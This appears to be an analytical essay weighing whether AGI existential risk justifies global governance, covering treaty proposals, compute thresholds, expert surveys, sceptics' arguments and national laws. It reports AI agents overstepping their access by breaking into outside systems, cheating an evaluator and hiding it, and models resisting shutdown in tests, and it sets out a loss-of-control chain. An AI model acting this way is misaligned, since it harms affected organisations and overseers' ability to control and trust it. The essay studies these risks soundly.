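# Does existential risk from AGI justify global governance when earlier international regimes were weak?

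## The argument, premise by premise

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds them at nearly all. Many researchers, former heads of government and senior UN figures argue that AGI developed without binding rules could destroy humanity or permanently cripple it, and that states must therefore govern it together. Critics doubt that a new treaty would do better than earlier ones, many of which required little of states or changed little. Some also fear that a bad agreement would increase the danger.

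### The terms

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A tyranny that nobody could ever remove would count even if everyone survived under it, but a war that killed hundreds of millions would not count if the survivors could rebuild.

Unregulated AGI means AGI developed without binding public rules that limit its dangers. Company pledges are not binding, since a company can drop them when it likes. An international regime is the set of rules, institutions and habits that states use to govern a single issue together, such as civil aviation. Global governance is a broader term for common rules on a worldwide problem, from shared reporting to a binding ban, and does not require a world government.

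People who call earlier regimes weak may mean that the treaties demanded little, that states broke them, or that they had little effect. Speed limits show the difference. A limit of 200 kilometres an hour is so lax that nearly everyone keeps it. A limit of 50 is much stricter, but half the drivers may ignore it. If the road is so potholed that nobody could drive faster than 50, everyone keeps the limit but it has no effect. High compliance alone therefore proves little about a treaty, and calling a treaty weak is not an objection until the critic says which fault it had. Stricter terms might fix shallow demands but would probably make poor compliance worse.

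People also mean different things by AGI. Glenn (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, a set of slides for former presidents of the UN General Assembly, divides it into three stages. Early AGI equals or surpasses human intelligence in diverse cognitive tasks, and some people say it has already arrived. Mid AGI can rewrite its own code and improve itself repeatedly. Glenn puts it two to five years away and warns that without regulation people might be unable to turn it off. Later AGI becomes superintelligence beyond human control. Most of the fear is about systems that improve themselves and what they might become. Someone who takes "AGI" to mean a slightly better version of today's chatbots will find the argument far less plausible than someone who pictures a machine redesigning itself, and they may never notice that they are talking about different things.

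### The five premises

Supporters rarely set the argument out in full. Put in order, it runs:

1. Unregulated AGI carries a real chance of existential catastrophe.
2. Rules within countries would not remove that chance.
3. Common rules among states could reduce it, despite the record of earlier regimes.
4. Common rules would not create greater dangers than the ones they reduced.
5. With stakes this high, a real chance of reducing the risk is reason enough to try.

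The first four premises are claims about what machines and governments are likely to do, so evidence can count for or against them. The fifth is about how to choose when the odds are poor and the possible loss is enormous, and no treaty record can settle that.

The wording is deliberately modest. "A real chance" is much less than a probability of one half, and "could reduce" is much less than "would prevent". Supporters often claim more than they need to. Club of Rome's *Urgency of creating governance of Artificial General Intelligence*, for instance, calls it "inevitable" that humanity will lose control of AGI without national and international regulation. Describing one plausible way for developers to keep control without such regulation would refute that claim, but not the modest premise. However, the smaller the chance of catastrophe, and the smaller the share of it that a regime could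 remove, the more the argument depends on the fifth premise, and the more a regime's own drawbacks and dangers count against it.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of proposals published since 2023, supports the claim that domestic rules fall short with three reasons why researchers prefer international agreements. The supply chain for AI hardware is global, so checking compliance will probably take cooperation across borders. Harm from AI does not stop at borders. And states that compete with one another may neglect safety for fear of falling behind. The first reason concerns how to check rules once they exist. The other two matter more to the claim, because they explain why a careful country might stay exposed to a careless one and might even loosen its own rules.

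The record of earlier regimes bears on the premise about common rules. A poor record lowers the odds that an AGI regime would work, but it defeats the premise only if it brings those odds close to zero or if the causes of past failures would be at least as strong for AGI.

Debates about the argument often blur three questions: whether a regime is needed, whether one is possible, and whether an attempt is justified. Someone can think a regime is needed but not possible. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) comes close to that position for the present, suggesting that rapid progress may become politically feasible only in a crisis, once the consequences of inaction are too serious to ignore. That political forecast does not reduce the need for rules, or settle whether governments should prepare an agreement now to have ready when a crisis comes.

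### What "some form" of governance covers

The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed range from reporting requirements to bans. Incident reporting is one of the least demanding. Companies must report harm that their AI systems cause, and citizens can report it too. Scholefield and colleagues value incident reporting partly because people may respond only to concrete harm, so a public record of incidents could build support for stricter measures. Joint scientific assessment is slightly more demanding. The review's main example is the *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, which had contributions from 33 countries.

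Common tests come next. Several governments have set up AI safety institutes, public bodies that test frontier models (the most capable at a given time). The British and American institutes have jointly tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Under an agreement, such institutes would probably have to accept one another's results, because each may get deep access only to models built in its own jurisdiction. The British institute itself has acknowledged that the tests cannot yet be used to certify a system as safe. A model that does poorly on a test of dangerous knowledge is probably harmless in that respect, but one that does well is not necessarily dangerous, and nobody can list in advance every way a system might do harm.

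Robert Trager and colleagues have proposed an International AI Organisation that would certify states, rather than companies, as meeting common standards. To earn a certificate, a state would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states. States that stayed out would therefore lose markets, which would give even a reluctant government a commercial reason to join.

In a framework convention, states first agree on broad aims and loosely defined duties, then fill in the details through later protocols, as they did with the UN climate convention. The Council of Europe used this form in 2024 for the first legally binding international treaty on AI. Framework conventions deliberately demand little at first, in the hope that states will accept stricter demands as knowledge and political will grow. That may not happen, and even advocates of the form advise listing the intended protocols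 at the start, with timetables for negotiating them.

The strictest proposals regulate AI development itself. Most set a threshold for compute, the computing power used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. More compute has tended to produce more capable models, and the specialised chips that supply it come from few makers, so governments can trace them more easily than ideas or data. The proposed thresholds vary widely. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil suggest 10²¹ FLOP. The campaign group PauseAI suggests 10²⁵, ten thousand times higher, which is also the level at which European Union law treats a general-purpose model as a systemic risk. Some plans set more than one threshold. Under Tolga Bilge's draft, only a joint international laboratory could develop models above 10²³ FLOP, and nobody could go beyond 2.5 × 10²⁵. Any threshold soon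 becomes outdated because better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute, and one pair of researchers thinks regulators might have to revise thresholds every couple of months.

Scholefield and colleagues themselves recommend something in between, a conditional treaty. Developers could train models above a compute threshold only under audit. Public institutes would examine each model at intervals during its development, and accredited auditors would examine the company's security and how it manages risk. If the institutes found the risk unacceptable, the state concerned would have to make sure that development paused. The treaty would ideally cover military as well as civilian models, and according to the review it would need both the United States and China to be effective. States would enforce the treaty themselves, which leaves open what happens when a state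 declines to pause its own project.

Other researchers in the review think no treaty is feasible in the near future because the great powers are rivals, the United States, China and the European Union regulate AI differently, and treaties are slow to negotiate and ratify. They would rather strengthen the existing patchwork of summits, standards bodies and voluntary codes.

Global governance can range from incident reporting to a ban with inspections, so it is easy to agree with the conclusion without specifying what it requires. Hardly anyone objects to incident reporting, but reporting alone would not stop a dangerous project. A ban with inspections might stop one, but it is far harder to negotiate and gives its enforcers far more power. The premises must all hold for the same form of governance. A supporter cannot assume a strict ban when claiming that common rules could reduce the risk,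 then assume a harmless reporting scheme when claiming that those rules would create no greater danger.

### Who makes the argument

The most formal version of the argument so far comes from an expert panel on AGI, chaired by Glenn, that reported to the UN Council of Presidents of the General Assembly in May 2025. Its members included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, the Chinese scholar Lan Xue and the Estonian technology investor Jaan Tallinn. The Millennium Project, the futures-research organisation that Glenn heads, summarises the case in its announcement *High-Level AGI Expert Panel makes recommendations for the United Nations* (2025). According to the announcement, AGI could emerge within this decade and could bring great benefits to science and health, but it also poses "unprecedented risks", including loss of control and threats to humanity's existence.

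The panel asked for five things, which Glenn's slides set out in more detail:

- a special session of the UN General Assembly on AGI;
- a global observatory to track progress and give governments early warning;
- an international system for certifying AGI as secure and trustworthy;
- a UN framework convention with flexible protocols;
- a study of whether a UN agency for AGI is feasible.

None of these is a ban. The panel proposed only a feasibility study for an agency, and Glenn describes managing AGI as far more complex than managing nuclear systems, which is the International Atomic Energy Agency's job.

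The panel's list of dangers is broader than the first premise requires. Besides uncontrollable systems, it covers weapons of mass destruction, attacks on power grids and banks, and the concentration of power. Imagining the Digital Future's *Work must begin today on forging international agreements on global governance* quotes the panel's warning that AGI in few hands could "create global monopolies over intelligence, innovation and industrial production". Whether such a monopoly is an existential danger depends on whether anyone could later break it. The panel also lists the loss of AGI's future benefits as a catastrophic risk in its own right. Critics of strict rules can cite this risk in their favor, because a regime that delayed AGI for decades would also delay its cures and discoveries.

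The report is not a UN decision. *Governance of the transition to AGI* (dw2, 2025) explains that the Council of Presidents dates from 1992 and consists of all former presidents of the General Assembly, and compares it to Britain's House of Lords. Its members have held high office but no longer act for the Assembly. Some of the press missed this, including Oneindia, whose *UN Flags Risks Of Advancing Human-Like AI, Calls For Urgent Action* opened by reporting that the United Nations had issued a cautionary statement. The panel did formally submit its report to the Assembly's president. A year later, in May 2026, Glenn was still listing a request by member states for a special session as a point for discussion, and was quoting Bengio's regret that the UN's separate scientific panel on AI had no working group on AGI.

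Other supporters find the treaty record encouraging. In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, a September 2026 opinion article in TIME, Robinson and Üzümcü argue that people have governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI. Mary Robinson was president of Ireland and then UN High Commissioner for Human Rights. Ahmet Üzümcü ran the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which inspects states under the treaty banning those weapons. Both had also backed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a 2025 appeal for governments to agree on verifiable and enforceable limits by the end of 2026.

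Robinson belongs to The Elders, a group of former leaders that made a similar appeal to history in *AI Principles for Leaders*, published four days after the article. The group points out that leaders have restricted nuclear weapons, banned chemical weapons and repaired the ozone layer, and concludes that "difficult things can be achieved with decisive leadership".

These precedents show that rivals can sometimes agree to limit dangerous technology. But they were chosen because they succeeded, so we can't use them to estimate how often such agreements succeed. A sceptic's list of broken treaties has the same limitation. The precedents also don't show that AGI is more like chemical weapons, which few armies much wanted to keep, than like a technology that every government hopes will make it rich.

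The current UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, also warned in September 2026 of a possible existential risk from advanced AI and called for global safeguards, independent checks and agreed limits, according to *UN rights chief warns how AI could pose ‘existential risk to humanity’* (Katanich, 2026). Türk speaks for a UN office, but like the former Assembly presidents, he cannot commit the UN's member states.

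### Three conclusions

People draw conclusions of very different strength from the same premises. The mildest is that common rules are worth attempting. The five premises are meant to support this conclusion, and it is enough to justify most of the panel's requests, because an observatory and a feasibility study are cheap and governments could abandon either if it proved useless.

The claim that states are obliged to try is stronger than the claim that trying is worthwhile, and it needs a further premise about duty. The Elders make the stronger claim when they accuse governments of failing in their responsibility to protect their peoples and call on the United States and China to begin negotiations. Their premise is that a government's first responsibility is to protect its citizens, and that it cannot leave this task to the companies building AI. This duty is easiest to defend when trying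 requires little sacrifice, and harder if a state must restrain its own developers before it knows whether its rivals will do the same. The Elders ease this difficulty by saying that cooperation should make AI safe without slowing progress, a combination that supporters of a ban think impossible.

The strongest conclusion is that states may impose the rules on others that refuse them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues for this openly in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026). He wants an international halt to the growth of AI capabilities before superintelligence, with the most powerful chips gathered in a limited number of supervised data centres, as his institute's draft treaty proposes. He reasons that a product that endangers only willing customers is a matter for them and the seller, while one that harms bystanders is a matter for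 a city or a country. He thinks superintelligence would kill people on the other side of the planet, so a ban that left it legal in Iceland alone would protect nobody. He concludes that the great powers should warn any state that builds an unmonitored data centre, and should destroy the site with conventional weapons if diplomacy fails. He applies this even to North Korea, which he thinks would not respond with its nuclear weapons.

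Someone could accept all five premises and still reject that conclusion, because it also depends on the claims that only a universal ban would help, that the threat of force would deter states more often than it provoked them, and that the risk of war is smaller than the risk from the data centre. If a partial agreement would bring real safety, the case for striking a state that stays outside it is much weaker.

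*International Law Cannot Prevent Extinction Either*, a direct reply to Yudkowsky's essay from the same year, agrees that superintelligence is dangerous but rejects his remedy. It argues that powerful states break treaties whenever it suits them, that each may expect to win an AI race outright, and that a flawed treaty would stop the most careful developers while authoritarian governments continued in secret.

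## Whether unregulated AGI could end or ruin human civilization

Yudkowsky and the critic who answered him disagree about treaties, but both assume that superintelligence is dangerous. Many computer scientists and policy scholars do not share that assumption. If they are right, the case for global governance fails because its first premise is false, and the record of earlier treaties hardly matters.

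### Three routes to catastrophe

Supporters usually describe three ways AGI could cause an existential catastrophe. People could lose control of a system with aims of its own, someone could deliberately use AI to do enormous harm, or states racing for advantage could cause a disaster none of them wanted.

Bengio, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, describes the loss of control in some detail. His account comes down to five steps:

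1. A company builds a system that matches the best human AI researchers. It need not match people at everything else.
2. The company runs hundreds of thousands of copies without a break. Research speeds up so much that AGI may give way to superintelligence within months.
3. The system ends up with aims its makers did not intend, because engineers design how it learns but do not directly design how it behaves.
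4. Almost any aim is easier to achieve for a system that stays switched on and gains influence, so the system resists shutdown.
5. Once the system can defeat people with near certainty, it has no reason to bargain with them. If robots can do the physical work, it does not need them either.

Bengio explains the unintended aims by comparing the system to a team of lawyers. When developers give it a goal and safety instructions in ordinary language, nothing goes wrong if the goal is easy to reach under every reading of the instructions. If the goal is hard to reach, the system is likely to settle on a reading that follows the letter of the instructions but defeats their purpose, which requires neither malice nor consciousness. A more capable system will find more such readings.

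All five steps have to happen. Someone who gave each step a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones had happened, would put the probability of all five at about 3%. At 90% per step, the probability would be about 59%. People who disagree only moderately about each step can therefore reach very different overall estimates.

People could misuse even an AGI that does what it is told. Making a dangerous pathogen or attacking a power grid takes rare skills, and few of the people who have them want mass death. An AI model that supplied those skills would let many more people try. But even a severe plague would probably leave enough people to rebuild, so permanent tyranny may be the more likely existential outcome of misuse. Dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse orders, and AI that replaced them would remove that check.

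States racing to build AGI might test less, or give untested systems control of weapons. A state falling behind might also attack before its rival's lead became permanent. Miotti (2026) says in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* that superintelligent systems could overpower countries' national security institutions. A government that believed this would have a strong motive to strike first. Such a war would probably leave survivors who could recover, so the race matters mostly because it raises the chance of losing control of AGI or of one side dominating permanently.

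### The evidence by late 2026

The broadest scientific assessment comes from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), whose 40 members the UN General Assembly appointed. In its preliminary report, published in July, the panel concluded that AI capabilities are improving faster than methods for managing risk, and that this gap may lead to catastrophic outcomes. It found no reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous systems. In laboratory tests, AI systems had violated safety instructions in order to avoid being shut down, and leading models were getting better at recognising when they were being tested, which makes good test results harder to trust. The panel also warned that novices might misuse AI for cyberattacks and in biotechnology, and that concentration of AI in a few firms and countries could enable "authoritarian capture".

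Maria Ressa, the journalist who chairs the panel with Bengio, called the report "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", according to a transcript of the United Nations' *Hybrid briefing by the UN Secretary-General*. She reasoned that 40 people from different countries can agree only on well-supported claims, so the more alarming ones are left out. The same process would also remove confident reassurance. "Catastrophic" is also a looser word than "existential". The panel's list of misuses includes fraud and disinformation, neither of which is likely to end civilization.

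According to UN News' *'The science is here'*, Bengio said at the launch that science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. That is true, but the lack of a guarantee is weak evidence by itself, because few technologies come with one. It carries more weight alongside signs that systems already behave in the way people fear, and some such signs appeared that summer.

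Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing on cybersecurity tasks got past network restrictions and broke into parts of OpenAI's own systems and into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* reports that the agents communicated across runs that were supposed to stay separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, all without a human directing the individual steps. Booth (2026) writes in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that Hugging Face went to the police before it knew whose models were responsible. The immediate damage was limited, but Booth notes that the same behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have done much more harm.

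OpenAI first treated the breach as a security problem. Its *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* now attributes the breach to models that resorted to "misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks". This is close to Bengio's warning two years earlier that a hard goal would push a system towards loopholes. The incident supports his account of how unintended behaviour arises, but it offers much less evidence about his last two steps, since the agents were trying to do well on their tasks and people did stop them.

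Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained access to outside systems during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic judged that they had disregarded evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, though it found no attempt at concealment. Its first search, through about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four cases, which dated from January. A later search of some 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. It is reassuring that such cases are rare, but less so that the company took about seven months to notice one of them.

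Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, argue that talk of rogue agents in the OpenAI case hides managers' decisions about how to build the test and what to connect it to. They have a point, and the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI partly agrees. In its September announcement, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel called neglect of basic cybersecurity the immediate lesson. Its graver concern was that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling": current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal what they do, so safeguards designed today may fail against agents that understand them.

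However, carelessness and misalignment can both be explanations, because a company can be careless with a system that also behaves badly. The first premise concerns AGI in the hands of real companies, including careless ones. The panel was cautious in interpreting the evidence and gave no probability or date for a severe loss of control. The next day, Deccan Chronicle's *Facts Over Fear* (2026) reported that the panel had warned against "apocalyptic" rhetoric about AI.

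Outside evaluators have also checked how dangerous current models are. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models' misalignment was unlikely to cause catastrophic harm. The company had raised its rating of that risk from "very low" to "low", according to a blog post on the report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the argument for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic damage. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that the company's methods would detect a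 higher risk if there were one.

Their review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. The company could have vetoed it but made no redactions. Still, this is probably the most useful evidence for the first premise. Sceptics can fairly cite it against anyone who says that today's models threaten human survival. But AGI would by definition remove the safety that comes from limited capability, and developers are working hard to overcome those limits. Anthropic concedes that dangerous abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

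AI capability may not stay limited for long. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again rated catastrophic risk from the July models as low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In a separate assessment, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably in large part because AI was helping with the work. Bengio's second step has therefore begun in a mild form. But doubling the pace is still far from reaching superintelligence within months, and the speed-up could level off.

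### How likely researchers think it is

In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues at the research group AI Impacts ran one of the largest surveys on the question, published as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They heard from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, about 15% of those invited. They asked about extinction in three ways, putting each version to a separate random group.

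| What the researchers had to estimate | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| The chance that future AI advances cause human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% |
| The chance that human inability to control advanced AI causes the same outcome | 10% | 19.4% |
| The chance that future AI advances cause the same outcome within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high answers. The group asked about extinction from losing control of AI gave a median twice as high as the group asked about extinction from AI by any route, even though the first can't be more likely than the second, which includes it. Many respondents were apparently reacting to the wording more than reporting a settled belief. Knowing how to build AI systems doesn't make someone good at long-range forecasting, and nobody can have a track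 record at predicting extinction. Researchers who worry about the subject may also have been more likely to reply.

Forecasters with good track records are less worried about extinction from AI than AI experts are. In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 89 superforecasters, chosen for their accuracy on shorter-range questions, and 80 subject experts about threats to humanity. The median chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts, and months of debate did little to close the gap. But the superforecasters badly underestimated how fast AI would improve. They gave it a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did so.

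Headline interviews add little evidence. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* reports one person's opinion, though a well-informed one. The surveys show that many people who know the field do not regard extinction as absurd, but they cannot establish whether the true chance is nearer to one in ten or one in a thousand.

### The case that the danger is a myth

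Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at Georgia Tech, thinks AGI is the wrong thing to worry about. His *AGI: the illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance* (*Journal of Cyber Policy*, 2025) traces the fear of AGI to three fallacies. People assume that machine intelligence can be general or unlimited, when every machine is built for particular tasks. They attribute wants and a survival instinct to machines that have neither. And they assume that superior calculation would bring unlimited power over physical resources and social institutions. As Malone summarizes the article, AI cannot survive or act in the physical world on its own. Mueller would prefer separate rules for each field, with doctors regulating medical AI and lawyers dealing with copyright.

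He is right that the term has no fixed meaning. Experts also have doubts about AGI as a research goal. Tech Policy Press notes that 77% of those polled by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence preferred to prioritise systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits. However, that question measured their priorities, not how likely they thought extinction was. The danger also doesn't depend on how AGI is defined. In Bengio's account, a system needs to excel only at AI research to start the chain, which takes far less than unlimited intelligence.

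Mueller's charge of anthropomorphism is somewhat weaker now than when it was made. OpenAI's agents broke into another company because they had a hard task and a way around the obstacles, and they needed no survival instinct to do it. Mueller could reply that people set the task, but those people did not want the break-in, and the argument for existential risk requires only that what people get from AI can differ from what they ask for.

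The loss-of-control argument is weakest on physical power. Computers need electricity, chips and repair crews, and people control all three. An AGI system would have to hire or deceive people, or run enough robots to replace them. Bengio expects AGI to speed up robotics, which is plausible, but nobody has shown how a system would get from breaking into computers to holding power that people could not take back. This problem does not apply to misuse or to races between states, because the people involved already have factories and armies.

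### The case that AI is a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), accept that AI may change the world as much as electricity did, but expect this to take decades. They argue that building useful products takes longer than improving AI methods, and that getting organisations to change how they operate takes longer still. Factories took decades to get much benefit from electric motors, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and production lines. Adoption is even slower where mistakes can kill people. One widely used tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

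They also distinguish intelligence from power, arguing that a clever system can do only what people and institutions let it do. A system that took its instructions too literally would fail at ordinary jobs long before anyone trusted it with important ones. They doubt that AI will ever be much better than trained people at forecasting political events or persuading others to act against their own interests. Engineers can also control a system without perfecting its aims, for example by limiting its access, monitoring it and building in automatic cut-offs. On this view, an arms race is mostly a problem for each industry's regulators, and defences against misuse belong mainly at the places an attacker would target.

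Narayanan and Kapoor make a better argument than Mueller, because they accept that AI will become very capable and still deny that catastrophe follows. Their argument also fits much of the evidence. Ordinary security measures might well have prevented the 2026 break-ins, which is what Narayanan and Kapoor would expect of AI accidents.

However, Narayanan and Kapoor's account of slow adoption fits hospitals much better than AI laboratories. AI companies can use a new model in their own research immediately, with no patients or building inspections to delay them, and METR's estimate suggests that this has already sped up their work. OpenAI's agents also took access that nobody had given them, rather than waiting for an institution to grant them power. And METR attributed the low risk at Anthropic mainly to limited capability, whereas the normal-technology view would lead us to hope that controls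 contributed more. Narayanan and Kapoor may still be right about the pace of change in the wider economy. That would give people more time to respond, but it would not protect them from a system that became dangerous inside the company that built it.

### Jet engines in 1920

Miotti, the founder of the campaign group ControlAI, called for a treaty in the online magazine *Persuasion*. He argues that engineers grow AI systems from data without understanding the result, and quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying we understand perhaps three percent of what happens inside them. He sees no technical way for people to control something vastly more capable than they are, and concludes that governments must prohibit superintelligence. Even if one scientist found a solution, he adds, nothing would stop a less careful company or country from going ahead without it.

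Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, responded that this was like banning jet engines in 1920. The first jet aircraft flew in 1939, so a regulator in 1920 could not have known how the engines would work or which parts would fail. A ban would have prevented modern air travel in order to avoid accidents that engineers later learned to prevent. LeCun has long held that today's language models lack the understanding of the physical world and the ability to plan that human-level intelligence requires. He also thinks that the wish to dominate comes from our evolution as social animals, so an AI would have it only if engineers built it in.

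The comparison with jet aircraft is a good argument against writing detailed rules for machines that nobody has designed, but a weaker argument for waiting to regulate. Engineers made jets safer by studying crashes, each of which killed at most a few hundred people. Nobody could learn from losing control of a superintelligence in the same way. The timing may also differ. Bengio points out that treaties can take years or decades to put in place, while nobody knows when AGI will arrive, and most researchers, including him, failed to foresee how soon something like ChatGPT would work. Governments also regulated aviation before jets existed. In 1919, they signed a convention on air navigation in Paris, with general rules for the aircraft of the time.

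Miotti overreaches in the other direction and, like the Club of Rome, claims more than the argument needs. Nobody has found a way to control superintelligence, but that does not show that nobody will, and his essay gives no estimate of how likely the catastrophe is.

### What the premise needs

The first premise requires only a real chance of catastrophe. The evidence as of 2026 makes it reasonable to believe there is one, although nobody can reliably estimate its size. AI systems have already pursued tasks in ways that their developers did not intend and failed to prevent, and outside reviewers attribute the current safety of one leading company's models mostly to limits that its developers are trying to overcome. The steps from there to permanent disaster remain speculative, but anyone who dismisses them altogether must be confident that AI will stay weak, that people will keep control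 of whatever it needs, or that safeguards will improve in time. The fifth premise covers how small a chance still calls for action.

The premise is also about unregulated AGI, so it matters whether rules would change the danger. The surveys do not measure whether they would. Suppose one researcher expects a 9% chance of catastrophe without good rules and 1% with them, and thinks good rules are as likely as not. Another expects 5% whatever governments do. Both will answer 5%, but only the first researcher's estimates give a reason to regulate.

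Some of the danger clearly depends on rules. Governments could require companies to isolate dangerous tests and report break-ins promptly. Rules could not supply a method for controlling superintelligence, but they could keep companies from building it before a method existed. Bengio goes further and says that with perfect coordination, solving the control problem would not be strictly necessary, because everyone could refrain from the risky experiments. What the rules cover would matter a great deal. OpenAI used the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in only internally, so a law that applied only to products on sale would have missed it.

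## Whether rules within countries would be enough

To prevent another break-in like OpenAI's, a government could act alone and pass a law covering the models companies use in-house. But according to the second premise, even good national laws would leave a real chance of catastrophe, because other countries might not pass similar ones.

### The least careful developer

Supporters of global governance argue that countries share the danger because an AI system that escaped control in one country could attack computers in all of them, and a pathogen designed with AI would spread with travellers. On this view, every country's safety depends on the least careful developer able to build a dangerous system, wherever that developer is.

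When a country emits a tonne less carbon dioxide, the atmosphere holds roughly a tonne less, even if its neighbours do nothing. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer described the opposite case, an island where each resident builds the sea wall along their own stretch of coast. The sea comes in over the lowest stretch of wall, so nobody gains by building higher than that.

AI could resemble either case. Suppose ten developers can build dangerous systems. Nine of them each have a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and the tenth has a 5% chance, so the total risk is about 5.9%. Laws that made the nine perfectly safe would lower it only to 5%, while bringing the tenth up to the others' standard would lower it to 1%. But if all ten carried a 1% risk, stopping any five would cut the total from 9.6% to 4.9%. How much national laws achieve therefore depends on how much of the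 danger comes from developers in the countries that pass them.

A developer's carelessness also matters only if its system is capable. In July 2026, British and American government testers examined Kimi K3, a model that Moonshot AI in Beijing was about to let anyone download. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. But it was less capable than the best American models. In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for those models, and it completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. And the least careful developer is not always abroad, since the models that broke into real companies that summer were American.

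### Yudkowsky's case for a ban everywhere

In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, published in April 2026, Yudkowsky treats superintelligence as an extreme version of the sea wall. He contrasts it with campaigns against coal, where partial success is worth something because preventing one coal-fired power station leaves the world slightly cooler a century later. He argues that stopping 5% of AI research would only delay everyone's death slightly, not save 5% of people. The delay would be less than 5%, because researchers work in parallel and the others would continue at nearly the same pace.

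He thinks stopping one person or company would achieve just as little. If the head of Google DeepMind tried to close it, Google would appoint someone else. If Google gave up AI, its researchers would move to competitors. He told backers of a national ban on new data centres that a superintelligence could kill people just as easily from a data centre abroad. They later added to their proposal a ban on exporting AI chips to countries without similar rules.

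His biggest assumption is that superintelligence would be fatal whoever built it. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review of the book he wrote with Nate Soares, identifies three claims behind this: a superintelligence could destroy humanity, it would almost surely have a goal that led it to do so as a side effect, and every existing plan to prevent this would fail. A review in Lawfare calls the book's central thesis unproven. If a careful developer had even a moderately better chance of keeping control than a careless one, who built it first would matter, and one country's laws could help by making the leading developer careful.

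Yudkowsky also assumes that a short delay is worth almost nothing, but researchers might use a few extra months to find better ways of controlling AI, and governments might use them to negotiate. The halt he proposes is itself a much longer delay, so the disagreement is about how much time people need and whether they would use it well.

His point about replacement is convincing for researchers and companies but not for chips, which he identifies as the resource in shortest supply. If a government shuts down one company, rivals buy the chips it would have used, but nobody can quickly make up for a fall in the total supply. The few countries that control that supply could therefore slow developers everywhere, including in countries with no AI laws.

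The argument also applies only to extinction. One country's laws can help against smaller disasters, such as the 2026 break-ins, even if no other country copies them.

### What domestic laws require

Three American states and the European Union have passed the main laws aimed at developers of frontier models in the West.

| Law | In force from | What the largest developers must do |
|---|---|---|
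| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and protect whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Meet similar duties and, from 2028, undergo an independent audit every year |
| EU AI Act | August 2025, for general-purpose models | Test the most powerful models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the models secure |

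The state laws require companies to write safety frameworks explaining how they test for catastrophic risks and what they will do about them, but the laws do not set a level of danger at which training must stop. New York's legislature first passed a version that barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law dropped that rule. The heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a small, careless company can avoid them. New York's fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, which a company of that size could easily afford.

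SB 53 covers some models that never go on sale. Large developers must assess the catastrophic risks of using their models internally and send summaries to the state. But a loss of control counts as a critical incident only if it kills or injures someone. The Hugging Face break-in hurt nobody, so it would count only on other grounds, such as a model deceiving its developer in a way that clearly raised the risk of catastrophe.

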